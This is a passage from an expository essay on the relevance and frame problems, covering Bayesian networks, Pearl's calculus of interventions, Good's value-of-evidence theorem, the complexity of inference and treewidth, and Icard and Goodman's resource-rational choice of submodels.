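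The car example shows this. The only path from the gauge to the battery goes through the tank and the failure. Before she turns the key, the failure is an unknown common effect of the tank and the battery, so it blocks the path. Once the car has failed to start, the path is open. If she then looks inside the tank, the tank blocks the path again, and the gauge gives no further information about the battery.

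Two variables connected by an open path are usually, but not always, relevant to each other. Danks imagines that exercise speeds up someone's metabolism, which reduces weight, but also increases appetite, which adds weight. If the two effects cancelled exactly, exercise would be a cause of weight but give no information about it. Faithfulness is the assumption that no such coincidences occur. It also excludes variables that completely determine one another, as the perfectly accurate gauge and the tank do in this simplified car.

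For a reasoner with a great deal of knowledge, the main attraction is that the network can grow without making every question harder. Danks points out that a prediction about one node may need only the values of its near neighbours, however many distant nodes we add. The driver could add the capitals of Europe to her network, and as long as no path connected them to the car, she could ignore them all without considering them one by one. (When the neighbours' values are unknown, the calculation may have to go much further and can become very expensive.)

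A network can include variables that switch other connections on and off. Age affects whether a man can grow a beard but normally makes no difference for a woman, so the arrow from age to beard growth matters only when the variable "sex" is "male". This makes precise the idea of treating Dreyfus's contexts as unknowns, since the value of the context variable determines which other facts are relevant.

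### Actions that change one thing

So far the driver has only observed, but the logical frame problem is about actions, and ordinary conditional probabilities are not enough for those. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, compares "I saw that the barometer reads x" with "I set the barometer to x". Only the first is evidence about an approaching storm, yet simply updating on "the barometer reads x" would change our beliefs in the same way in both cases. Probabilities for every state of the world determine how to respond to any observation, but not what would happen if somebody interfered.

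The sleeping dog strategy, which assumes that a fact stays the same unless something indicates that it has changed, fails because it misses that a spoon in a tea-cup moves with the cup. Philosophers also suggested taking each state that the action rules out and moving its probability to the most similar states that remain. Somebody then has to specify which states are the most similar, and Pearl regards that task as the probabilistic version of the frame problem.

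His own solution starts from the idea that the world consists of separate mechanisms, each of which fixes one variable on the basis of its direct causes. An elementary action overrides one mechanism and leaves the others as they were. In the network, we delete the arrows pointing into the variable that the agent sets, give it its new value and calculate everything else as before. If the agent sets X to x, the probability of any state of the other variables is:

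P(state | do(X = x)) = the product of P(variable | its parents) for every variable except X, with X held at x

Suppose the driver pushes the gauge needle to "empty" with her finger. If she had found it there, she would have been sure that the tank was empty. Since she put it there herself, we delete the arrow from the tank to the gauge, and the probability of an empty tank stays at 0.1. If instead she drains the tank, the needle falls and the car will not start, but the probability of a flat battery does not change. An action can affect only what lies further down the arrows, so nobody has to write a frame axiom saying that draining the tank does not affect the battery.

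When the robot sets a new position for the cup, the method also updates the spoon's position, because that depends on where the cup is and whether the spoon is in it. The designer therefore does not need a separate rule for each way of moving a cup. Pearl makes the same point about repairing a circuit. Listing every component that someone might replace would be awkward and unnecessary, because we can work out the effects of a replacement from the diagram of how the circuit works.

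Facts also change when the agent does nothing. Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, objected to the usual default assumption that a fact remains true until something makes it false. A commuter who leaves his newspaper on a train can predict that it will be gone the next time he rides that train, without knowing who will take it or when. So they gave each kind of fact its own rule for how quickly its probability falls. Their robot foreman, which decides which truck to load next, might assume that the probability of a truck still being at the dock falls by 5 percent every 15 minutes. The probability is then about 0.81 after an hour and about 0.66 after two hours.

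The foreman can learn these rates by recording how long trucks stay. After it has recorded ten, the probability that a new arrival is still waiting starts at 1 and drops by a tenth as the wait reaches each of the ten recorded lengths of stay. In *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation*, from the same year, Dean and Kanazawa encoded their model as a dynamic network, which contains a copy of each variable for every moment. An arrow from "truck at dock now" to "truck at dock later" represents the truck's tendency to stay.

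*Action Networks* (2013) encodes a version of the Yale shooting problem in a similar way. Default logic gave no grounds for preferring the story in which Fred dies to the one in which the gun unloads itself, but a causal network does. Suppose that a loaded gun stays loaded during the wait with probability 0.99 and that a shot from a loaded gun always kills. Fred's death then doesn't count as an exception, because the network's probability table predicts it when someone fires a loaded gun. The gun unloads itself with a probability of only 0.01, so Fred dies with probability 0.99.

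Bayesian networks still have a frame problem, which Boutilier and Goldszmidt, in *The Frame Problem and Bayesian Network Action Representations*, identify with the need to spell out what an action leaves unchanged. In their example, dropping an object breaks it if the agent was holding it and it is fragile. Whether the object is broken afterwards depends on whether it was already broken, whether the agent held it and whether it is fragile, so the table has eight rows. Six of them merely state that the object stays as it was. The designer also has to provide an arrow and a table for every property that dropping never affects.

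They address this by letting the designer enter only the effects and having a program fill in the rest. They also shorten the tables by writing them as decision trees. If the agent was not holding the object, for instance, the tree can omit whether it is fragile. The result is about as compact as Reiter's later solution in classical logic, which lists for each property all the conditions under which an action changes it. So networks handle the logical frame problem roughly as well as logic does, and they can also represent actions that sometimes fail.

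A reasoner may not need a complete probabilistic model for this purpose. In *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (2012), Juba treats a frame axiom as a rule that is usually true and that a program can learn to use from examples. At worst, the rules' error rates add up, so if a deduction uses ten rules and each fails in at most 1 percent of cases, the conclusion fails in at most 10 percent. Using rules this way takes less data and computation than modelling how all the variables behave together, but a program that does only this can answer fewer kinds of question.

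### Learned causes as a guide to relevance

The designer supplied the arrows in all these examples. Children have no designer, yet by the age of six they know which of their actions have which effects. Glymour thought that how they learn this might solve the relevance problem. His infant daughter had to separate causes from things that merely occurred together. When she was hungry she both kicked and cried, but only the crying brought a parent. At night the lights came on before her parents arrived, but the lights did not bring them.

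Glymour imagines a "baby android" that starts with a fairly small set of features. It notes which of them occur together, in what order, and what happens when it acts. If two features are independent once it takes a third into account, it concludes that neither directly causes the other. It then forms more abstract features and repeats the procedure with them. To predict the result of an action, it needs to consider only a few possible causes and effects, because it has learned that the others are not connected.

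This works only if no unnoticed common cause affects the things the android observes. Glymour admits that this assumption is often false, but he expects the android to discover its mistakes. It may find a new feature that screens off two old ones from each other, or it may change one feature and see that the other stays the same. He wrote "I haven't a clue" about how his daughter combined such pieces into a coherent body of knowledge.

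Danks, who credits Glymour with introducing him to the idea, developed it into a theory of adult thought. He argues that learning, reasoning and decision-making share a store of knowledge structured approximately like graphical models, the family that includes Bayesian networks. Learning adds arrows to the store, and reasoning and decision-making use them. Since each arrow represents direct relevance, a mind that passes information along the arrows never updates unconnected items. It does not have to examine them and decide to leave them out, as Dennett's third robot did. Danks relies mainly on laboratory tasks in which the experimenters have already limited the information, and he leaves complex thinking in realistic situations to future work.

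He also raises a difficulty for his own theory. In most graphical models every arrow has the same meaning, but people's knowledge mixes several kinds of connection. For example, we know how cats and mice are classified (both are animals) and how they interact (cats eat mice).

Mixing the two kinds of link can make a question unanswerable. Danks borrows an example about cholesterol and heart disease from Spirtes and Scheines. If we leave out a third component, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. LDL and HDL are linked causally to heart disease but arithmetically to the total. If a doctor observes a patient's total, the network gives a probability of heart disease. But it gives no single answer about what would happen if she set the total to 100, because she could do that with 90 units of LDL and 10 of HDL or the reverse, and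 the two have very different consequences.

Danks considers keeping each kind of knowledge in its own graph, with a map showing that "cat" in one is the same as "cat" in another. But expert bird-watchers use both classification and ecology when they group birds, which suggests that people do not keep the two apart, and his own account of concepts already joins different kinds of graph. He also rejects reducing every link to a constraint on probabilities, because we would then lose information about what happens when somebody intervenes. He is more hopeful about decision networks, which already combine causal links with links for what the decision-maker knows and values, and which have well-defined methods of calculation. In the cholesterol case, he suggests, the right response may be simply to ask the doctor which intervention she has in mind. That is sensible, but the doctor needs to realise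 that total cholesterol is the wrong variable to ask about.

### Which evidence to use

After the car has failed and the gauge has read empty, the driver has two correct probabilities for a flat battery: 0.526 given the failure alone, and 0.1 given both facts. The requirement of total evidence, not Bayes' rule, determines which one she should act on. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who traces this requirement to Rudolf Carnap among others, says that if E is all the evidence a person has, her actual probability for H should be P(H|E). The driver knows both facts, so she should use 0.1.

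The requirement is about evidence she already has, so it doesn't explain why she should look at the gauge. I. J. Good gave the standard answer in 1967, when he proved that a coherent decision-maker should always be willing to collect free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson had published a forerunner of the argument in 1931.

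Suppose getting the car started today is worth $100 to the driver. A friend can bring either a can of fuel or a charged battery, but not both. Given that the car has failed to start, the probability that only the battery is at fault is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.474. The probability that only the tank is at fault is the same, and the remaining 0.053 is the probability that both are at fault. If the driver guesses which one to ask for, she has a 0.474 chance of starting the car, which is worth about $47.

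Now suppose she looks at the gauge first. With probability 0.474 it shows fuel, so she asks for the battery and the car is certain to start. With probability 0.526 it reads empty, so she asks for fuel, which works unless the battery is also flat. This second case adds 0.526 × 0.9, or another 0.474, to her chance of starting the car. The total is about 0.947, which makes her decision worth $95, twice its value without the gauge.

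The theorem holds because she can always ignore what she learns. Write e for a possible observation, A for an act and EU for expected utility, the average value of an act's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Then:

Σ P(e) × max EU(A|e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(A|e)

On the left, she chooses the best act for each observation, while on the right she chooses one act for all of them, which gives the value of deciding without looking. Choosing separately can't make her worse off on average, and it makes her better off if there is some chance that the observation will make another act strictly better than the one she would have chosen without looking.

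Evidence can therefore be relevant to a belief but useless for a decision. After the gauge has read empty, the driver could check the headlights. With the likelihoods from the earlier example, dim lights would raise the probability of a flat battery from 0.1 to 0.67. But she would ask for fuel whatever the lights showed, since even a charged battery cannot start a car with an empty tank.

Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of the gauge in poor light. However, Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion of Good's theorem "clearly false" and examines the assumptions behind the proof. One assumption is that looking does not itself change what the acts will achieve. For example, turning to the last page of a detective novel takes no effort, but it may spoil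 the book for someone deciding whether to spend the evening reading it.

The more serious limit for the relevance problem is the assumption that information is free. If the gauge is broken, having a garage check the tank is worth about $47 to the driver, so she should pay if the garage charges $30 and guess if it charges $60. To work that out, she has to list the possible readings and find the best response to each. Doing the same for the lights, the odometer and the weather would take time, and so would searching her memory for other things to check. If delay were harmless, Dennett's second robot would have been right to go on deducing consequences before it acted. With a bomb in the room, it had to determine which deductions were worth the delay, but calculating the value of each one would have delayed it further.

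### Who draws the arrows

The calculation showed that the gauge became relevant to the battery when the car failed. But someone had already picked five variables out of countless others, drawn four arrows between them and filled in the tables. A critic can fairly say that the model produced this result because the person who built it had already judged what was relevant.

The designer supplied only the direct connections, but many other facts about relevance follow from them. For example, nobody entered the fact that the gauge matters to the battery after a failure but not before. The five variables form ten pairs, and for each pair there are eight possibilities for which of the other three the driver has observed. That makes 80 questions about whether one variable is relevant to another, and the four arrows determine the answers to all of them, apart from the special cases that faithfulness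 excludes. For thirty variables, there are about 117 billion such questions.

Specifying the direct connections is still a lot to ask of a designer. A missing arrow has the same effect whether the designer left it out for a good reason or forgot it. If the network for Dennett's robot has no path from the position of the wagon to the position of the bomb, it implies that pulling out the wagon will leave the bomb in the room, and the robot can be blown up even if it calculates perfectly.

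The best Bayesian reply is that a reasoner can learn the arrows. Danks describes the general method, which is to look for the graphs that could have produced the data. Records of thousands of cars would show that empty tanks and flat batteries are independent overall but not among the cars that failed to start. That pattern is good evidence that arrows run from both to the failure to start.

Other patterns are less informative. If X influences Y and Y influences Z, the data may look the same as if Y influenced both X and Z. The two graphs give the same predictions for every observation but different ones for some actions, since changing Y affects X only in the second. To choose between them, the reasoner has to know whether X or Y came first, or else experiment, which is why Glymour's android pays attention to the order of events and the results of its own actions.

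A deeper limit is that learning of this kind starts from a list of variables. If the records have no column for corroded terminals, an algorithm that looks for arrows between columns will never draw one from corroded terminals to dim lights. The meaning of an arrow also depends on the list. Danks notes that exposure to a virus is a direct cause of symptoms in a graph that leaves out infection, and an indirect cause in one that includes it. A long list is not enough if it contains the wrong variables. The reasoner cannot learn from a column for total cholesterol alone that two patients with the same total may face very different risks.

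Data can sometimes reveal that a variable is missing. Dean and Kanazawa observe that if many trucks leave the dock at once, something has probably happened that the model does not include. In their example, the factory has announced over the loudspeakers that it will close in 15 minutes. A human foreman would soon make the connection. The robot can detect the drop in trucks from its records, but it has to come up with announcements as a variable before it can add them to the model. Glymour assumes that babies are born with some useful categories and form others as they learn. He mentions unpublished experiments in which adults used causal and statistical information to form more abstract categories, so the choice of variables need not be arbitrary. But he doesn't explain how a learner comes up with candidate variables.

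Xu and Wang, who defend a program called the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, have a broader objection. They take the relevance problem to be about an agent with too little knowledge and too little time, and they argue that the Bayesian approach does not adequately account for either limit. This is largely fair as a criticism of the definition of relevance. To compare P(H|E,K) with P(H|K), a reasoner needs both probabilities and must already have thought of E. Pearl's calculus reduces the need for probabilities, because it can derive some effects of actions when many of them are missing, provided the graph is complete. It does not help the reasoner think of E. When the car fails, the gauge becomes relevant to the battery whether or not the driver thinks of looking at it.

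## The computational cost of updating on everything

Suppose the driver had a correct network covering everything she knows, and could recall every fact in it when she needed to. She might still be unable to work out the probability that the battery is flat, because the calculation could take longer than her lifetime.

### Few numbers, many sums

Storing the network is easy. Thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each need at most 240 numbers, eight per variable, instead of the 2^30 − 1 (about 1.07 billion) that a full joint probability table would need.

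We can easily find the probability of a complete state of the world by multiplying thirty of those 240 numbers together. But the driver wants to know the probability of a flat battery given dim headlights, which leaves the other 28 variables unspecified. The direct method is to add up the probabilities of all their combinations, about 268 million, first with the battery flat and then with it charged. A laptop can do that. With a hundred variables, the network still needs at most 800 numbers, but the other 98 variables have about 3 × 10^29 combinations. A computer that added a billion per second would take about ten trillion years.

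Sometimes there is a shortcut. Suppose a hundred people stand in a line and pass along a message, which is either "yes" or "no". Each person repeats what she heard with probability 0.9 and otherwise says the opposite. If the first person says "yes", how likely is the last to say it? The 98 people in between could have given 2^98 different sequences of answers, but we can work down the line one person at a time instead. The second person says "yes" with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, the fourth with probability 0.756, and so on. The whole problem takes 99 small calculations.

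### A seating plan in disguise

Other networks have no known shortcut. Suppose a couple wants to seat their wedding guests at three large tables, and certain pairs of guests refuse to sit together. We can represent this as a Bayesian network in which each guest's table is a variable, with probability 1/3 for each table. For each such pair, we add a variable that is true if the two sit apart. We then add a variable, "peace", that is true if all the pairs sit apart.

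If three guests all hate each other, 6 of the 27 ways to seat them at three tables are peaceful, so the probability of peace is about 0.22. If a fourth guest hates the other three, the probability is zero, because three tables can't separate four people. So anyone who can tell whether the probability of peace is above zero can tell the couple whether a peaceful seating exists. For fifty guests there are about 7 × 10^23 seatings, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every list of quarrels.

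Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), give a general version of this construction, which converts any puzzle about which pairs of values may go together into a question about a network. They credit Gregory Cooper with the first proof, in 1990, that inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions, like a seating plan, are easy to check once found. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

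Cooper's result implies that no algorithm is fast on all networks if P ≠ NP, but it leaves open how many networks are hard. The result also doesn't depend on having much evidence. The wedding network contains none, so the difficulty is present before any updating starts.

Calculating the exact probability is harder still, because it requires counting the solutions, while the couple only wanted to know whether there was one. Multiplying the exact probability, 6/27, by the 27 possible seatings gives the number of peaceful ones. Kwisthout and Bodlaender (2009) note in *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* that even the yes-or-no version of exact inference is among the hardest problems in PP, a class of problems about whether more than half of the possibilities have some feature.

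### Would a rough answer do?

The driver doesn't need an exact probability to ask for a battery; "probably flat" would be enough. But Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a posterior to within any fixed margin smaller than 0.5 is also NP-hard in an arbitrary network with evidence. This is a weak requirement, since an answer of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5.

To see why, suppose an uncle reports after the wedding that it was peaceful. He always says this if it's true, and says it with probability 10^-30 if it's false. If no peaceful seating exists, the probability of peace given his report is zero. If at least one exists for the fifty guests, the prior probability of peace is at least 1.4 × 10^-24, over a million times the probability that the uncle is wrong, so the posterior is above 0.999999. Even an estimate of the posterior that could be off by 0.49 would therefore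 tell us whether a peaceful seating exists.

Without the uncle's report, we could estimate the probability of peace to within 0.01 by simulating some random weddings and counting the peaceful ones. The report makes this method impractical, because we can then use only the simulated weddings in which the uncle makes that report. If only one seating is peaceful, a computer would have to simulate about 7 × 10^23 weddings, on average, to produce one that we could use.

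These results are awkward for psychologists who model thought as Bayesian inference, because people draw sensible conclusions in seconds. The usual reply is that the mind only approximates the calculation. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that approximation alone doesn't solve the problem. For example, it is NP-hard to find the most probable explanation of some observations, and also NP-hard to find one that is nearly as probable, or even one whose probability reaches a fixed threshold, however low. They accept that the mind probably uses quick and inexact methods, but argue that calling a method approximate doesn't show that it is fast.

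"Approximate" also has several senses, and *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* (Kwisthout and van Rooij, 2013) distinguishes three. An approximate explanation may be almost as probable as the best one, it may resemble the best one, or it may come from a method that usually finds the best one. Suppose the best explanation of a patient's symptoms is flu and a sprained ankle. "Pneumonia and gout" might be almost as probable, although it shares neither diagnosis with it. "Flu and a broken ankle" resembles the best explanation but may be much less probable. Success in one sense does not imply success in the others, so a claim that the mind approximates Bayesian inference is hard to assess until someone says which sense is meant.

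Approximation can help in some cases, though. Kwisthout and van Rooij consider a reasoner who randomly fills in the details she hasn't observed and finds the best explanation. She repeats this several times, then takes a majority vote. If flu is the best explanation for 90 percent of the ways to fill in the details, a vote over five rounds is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If flu is the best explanation for only 51 percent of them, she needs about 13,500 rounds for the same reliability. So the method needs few rounds when the unobserved details rarely change the answer, and she doesn't have to know in advance which details matter. But she still has to find the best explanation in each round, and whether she can do that quickly depends on the structure of her network.

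### Treewidth

The line of people was easy because we could cut it at any point by asking about one person. Once we know what the fiftieth person said, nothing that happened earlier in the line matters to those who come later. Treewidth measures how close a network comes to this. To find it:

1. Link any two variables that are parents of the same variable, and ignore the direction of all the arrows.
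2. Put the variables into overlapping groups so that every linked pair is together in at least one group.
3. Join the groups into a tree, a diagram without loops, in such a way that the groups containing any particular variable are all connected to each other.
4. Take the size of the largest group and subtract one. The treewidth is the smallest number that any choice of groups can give.

The line has a treewidth of 1, since each group can consist of two neighbours. The network for the driver's car needs a group of three (battery, tank and failure to start), so its treewidth is 2.

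An algorithm can then do its sums within one group at a time and pass the result to the next group. If each of n variables has c possible values and the treewidth is tw, the running time is roughly proportional to c^tw × n, so the number of variables matters much less than how they are connected. For a hundred yes-or-no variables, the formula gives 3,200 steps with a treewidth of 5 and about 10^17 with a treewidth of 50.

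Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag say that engineers often turn this into the rule of thumb that every variable should have only a few parents. That helps, but it isn't always enough. In a model of a square orchard with 100 rows of 100 trees, where each tree can catch a disease only from its neighbours to the north and west, no tree has more than two parents. But to cut the orchard in half, we need to know the state of about 100 trees, which can be healthy or sick in 2^100 combinations. The treewidth is 100, so the method is infeasible even though every connection is between neighbours.

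### A theorem that lost its premise

Small treewidth is sufficient for fast inference. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argued in 2010 that it is also necessary for any algorithm that has to accept arbitrary networks. Cooper had shown that some networks are hard if P ≠ NP. Kwisthout and colleagues attributed the hardness to treewidth, arguing that the exponent in the running time has to grow almost as fast as the treewidth. They allowed that an algorithm might still be fast on special classes of networks by exploiting some other feature.

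The proof relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied, where a typical condition is "A or B or not C". ETH is the conjecture that this takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero.

ETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in a time of about

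2^O(n log log n / √log n)

in which the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An internal Claude model had found another such algorithm on October 16 without human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies provided computer-checked proofs.

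The 2010 paper pointed out that ETH is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because an algorithm for 3-SAT could be faster than exponential without being fast enough to show that P = NP. Such an algorithm has since been found, and P versus NP was still open when Fortnow wrote Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) in November.

| Result about Bayesian networks | What it assumes | After the refutation |
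|---|---|---|
| Inference is fast when treewidth is small | Nothing unproved | Stands |
| Exact inference is NP-hard (Cooper) | Nothing unproved, but P ≠ NP is needed to conclude that no fast algorithm exists | Stands |
| Approximate inference is NP-hard (Dagum and Luby) | The same | Stands |
| Small treewidth is necessary for fast inference (Kwisthout and colleagues) | ETH | Loses its support |

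Kwisthout (2015) extended the treewidth theorem to finding the most probable explanation when some variables are neither observed nor part of the explanation. That extension is no longer supported either.

The failure of ETH removes support for the claims that people derived from it but, as Fortnow points out, doesn't refute them. Nobody has used the new algorithms to make inference fast in networks with large treewidth, and a faster method for 3-SAT does not automatically make such inference fast. The new algorithms don't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, for instance, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

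The construction in the 2010 paper also remains valid. It turns puzzles into networks while raising the treewidth by at most three, so a similar lower bound for the puzzles, proved from some other assumption, would carry over to Bayesian inference. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the weaker assumption that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n^c) steps for some c between 0 and 1. Someone would have to work out how much of the treewidth theorem this assumption could restore.

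The refutation changes nothing yet for actual reasoners. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Hard cases and ordinary ones

A Bayesian might say that none of this matters much, because NP-hardness is about the worst case. The uncle at the wedding was a very unusual witness, and evolution had no reason to prepare us for him. Fortnow makes a similar observation about computing in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026). Algorithms for problems such as 3-SAT are now so good that "you'll rarely hit one you can't solve" unless you look for it.

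This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that NP-hardness alone proves the mind can't be Bayesian. But if ordinary cases are easy, a Bayesian theory of how people think ought to explain why. The models that succeed in the laboratory mostly deal with small, well-defined tasks, such as guessing where someone is heading in a maze from the path so far. The relevance problem is about a reasoner with a lifetime of knowledge, and success on such tasks is weak evidence that the same calculation would be quick at that scale.

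Kwisthout and van Rooij therefore ask modellers to name the features that keep real situations easy, prove that these features make the calculation fast, and give evidence that real situations have them. Small treewidth has been proven to make the calculation fast, but there is little evidence that human knowledge has it. Kwisthout and van Rooij point out that limiting treewidth stops a learning program from fitting its network too closely to accidents in the data. People seem to avoid that mistake too, so their networks may also have small treewidth. That is a reasonable guess, but people might avoid the mistake in some other way. Kwisthout and van Rooij's voting method also requires that unobserved details matter little, and they know of no study that confirms this for people's beliefs.

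Another response is that the mind uses rules of thumb instead of the full calculation. Van Rooij and Wright argue that this doesn't rescue a theory that gives the mind an intractable task, and that the theorist should revise the description of the task. If a rule of thumb gives the Bayesian answer only in certain situations, the accurate theory is that people solve the problem in those situations. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, goes further and denies that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality in any reasonable sense of "approximate".

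### How far cost and relevance come apart

Fodor thought that perception could be quick because it has access to so little of what we believe. Brooke-Wilson (2023), in *How Is Perception Tractable?*, argues that we have no compelling reason to believe this. Perception has to recover a detailed picture of the world from poor data, often within milliseconds, and he thinks this is a much harder computational problem than looking things up. It may take so much computation that the amount needed for access hardly matters.

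The orchard example suggests how this could be true. If we replace the trees with 10,000 patches of an image, each belonging to either an object or the background, and each patch depends on its neighbours in the same way, the treewidth is again 100. Denying the system access to the viewer's beliefs about botany or football would not reduce the treewidth. Even if Fodor is right that a system with little information has no trouble finding what is relevant, the system may still be unable to finish its calculation.

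So a reasoner can have trouble computing an answer even when it has no trouble identifying what is relevant. The couple planning the wedding have lists of guests and quarrels that contain all the relevant facts and no others, but they may still be unable to find out whether a peaceful seating exists. Dennett's robot, by contrast, had nothing difficult to calculate, but it didn't consult what it knew about the bomb in time.

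Updating can also take very little computation even when everything is relevant to everything else. Winter makes snow, flu and flat batteries more likely, so if we don't know the season, a flat battery is slight evidence that someone has flu. The same goes for any other pair of winter's effects. We could add a thousand more effects and the treewidth would still be 1, as long as winter was all that connected them. Fodor's claim that any belief may bear on any other therefore doesn't imply that updating is intractable, because that depends on how the beliefs are connected.

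Updating a very large network can be too slow even when its treewidth is small. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of variables, which computer scientists consider excellent, but the calculation still goes through all of them. For ten million yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 10, one update takes about ten billion steps, or ten seconds on a computer that does a billion steps per second. That is fast enough for diagnosing a car but much too slow for catching a falling cup. A method that goes through every variable also doesn't answer the philosophers' question, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, was how we manage without explicitly considering everything that is irrelevant.

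The reasoner could save time by first removing the variables that have no open path to her question. If nearly everything she knows is connected, as Fodor supposed, this will remove very little. To save more, she has to leave out facts that bear only slightly on the question, and choose them without first calculating how much each one matters.

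## Choosing a smaller model for the task

A reasoner who leaves out facts that bear only slightly on her question loses some accuracy and saves some effort. Icard and Goodman treat this as a trade-off. They start from a full model of everything a person knows about causes and effects, and ask which submodel she should use for a particular question, a problem they call the causal frame problem. Their answer is the submodel that minimizes the sum of lost accuracy and mental effort.

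Choosing a smaller model for a task is an application of resource rationality, which judges a way of thinking by how well it uses limited time and computing power. An answer can be resource-rational even if unlimited thought would have produced a better one.

### Measuring what a smaller model loses

Icard and Goodman measure the loss of accuracy by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL for short. Write P(x) for the probability that the full model gives to an answer x, and P\*(x) for the probability that the submodel gives it. Then:

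KL(P || P\*) = Σ P(x) × log₂ [P(x) / P\*(x)]

To calculate the divergence in bits, we take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the full model's probability to the submodel's for each possible answer, then average the results, using the full model's probabilities as weights. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. If the full model gives an answer a probability of one and the submodel gives it one half, the divergence is one bit. If the submodel gives a probability of zero to an answer that has a positive probability in the full model, the divergence is infinite.

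The best submodel is the one that minimises

KL(P || P\*) + c(P\*)

where c is the cost of using it. This might be a fixed charge for each variable, or a charge that rises with the treewidth. Some variables are free to drop. If what the reasoner has observed screens off a variable from her question, leaving it out saves effort and loses nothing.

### Mary's gloves

Suppose you see Mary wearing cycling gloves and wonder whether she has her bicycle with her. If she is going cycling, that explains the gloves, and she will have the bicycle. But she may be wearing them because she has lost her usual gloves. In the simplest version of this example, going cycling and having lost the gloves each have probability 0.5, and each cause always produces its effects. If neither cause is present, Mary still wears cycling gloves with probability 0.05 and has her bicycle with probability 0.05.

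In the full model, the probability of seeing the gloves is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.7625. So:

P(cycling | gloves) = 0.5 / 0.7625 ≈ 0.656

P(bicycle | gloves) = 0.656 + 0.344 × 0.05 ≈ 0.673

Now leave out the possibility that Mary has lost her usual gloves. The probability of seeing cycling gloves falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and the same calculation gives:

P(cycling | gloves) = 0.5 / 0.525 ≈ 0.952

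P(bicycle | gloves) = 0.952 + 0.048 × 0.05 ≈ 0.955

The smaller model is far too confident. The divergence is 0.594 bits, compared with an average of 0.060 bits for this network over more than seven million settings of the probabilities.

How much the overconfidence matters depends on what you do with the answer. If you only have to guess whether Mary has her bicycle, the best guess under both models is that she does, and you will be right with probability 0.673. But suppose someone offers you a bet in which you win $1 if she has it and lose $9 if she doesn't. Using the smaller model, you would expect to gain about 55 cents on average, when in fact you would lose $2.27 on average.

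Icard and Goodman also consider an agent that can't calculate the probability at all. It imagines one random situation that fits the evidence, drawn according to its model, and acts as if that situation were real. With the full model, it guesses "bicycle" 67.3 percent of the time, and so its chance of being right is

0.673 × 0.673 + 0.327 × 0.327 ≈ 0.56

With the smaller model, it guesses "bicycle" 95.5 percent of the time, and its chance of being right is

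0.673 × 0.955 + 0.327 × 0.045 ≈ 0.66

So this agent does better with the less accurate model, even before we count the effort it saves, because "bicycle" is the better guess and the smaller model makes the agent choose it more often. A majority vote over three samples from the full model would raise the agent's chance only to 0.59. The agent would need about twenty samples from the full model to match a single sample from the smaller one.

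But the advantage depends on the direction of the smaller model's error. Suppose Mary goes cycling only one day in five. The full model gives a probability of 0.36 that she has her bicycle, while the smaller one gives 0.84. The agent would be right 54 percent of the time with the full model and only 40 percent with the smaller one. Over all the settings that Icard and Goodman tried, the one-sample agent loses a small amount by ignoring the lost gloves, an average of 0.024 where a correct guess is worth 1.

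### How many days of weather to remember

Some questions have infinitely many relevant facts. Suppose air pressure is either high or low each day, and stays the same the next day with probability 0.9. Nobody observes the pressure directly, but the weather matches it (sun for high, clouds for low) with probability 0.8. To predict tomorrow's pressure, a reasoner should in principle consider the weather on every past day, because each day's weather is evidence about that day's pressure, which influenced the next day's pressure, and so on up to tomorrow.

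The influence of past pressure fades quickly. If we know only that the pressure was high ten days ago, the probability that it is high today is about 0.55. If the gap is thirty days, the probability is 0.5006. A reasoner can therefore cut the chain at some point in the past and treat high and low pressure as equally likely at that point.

How many days to include depends on how persistent the weather is and on the penalty for adding another day. Icard and Goodman set the penalty at 0.02 bits per day, a figure they call arbitrary. At that penalty, the best model includes one day if the probability that the pressure stays the same is at most 0.65, two days if it is 0.7 to 0.85, and three days if it is 0.9 or 0.95. If the penalty is above 0.148 bits per day, one day is enough in all these cases.

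This is a good answer to the claim that a reasoner with infinitely many relevant facts must be stuck. Even if Fodor is right that anything may be relevant to anything, the reasoner may still do best to look at only three facts.

### Causes that people leave out

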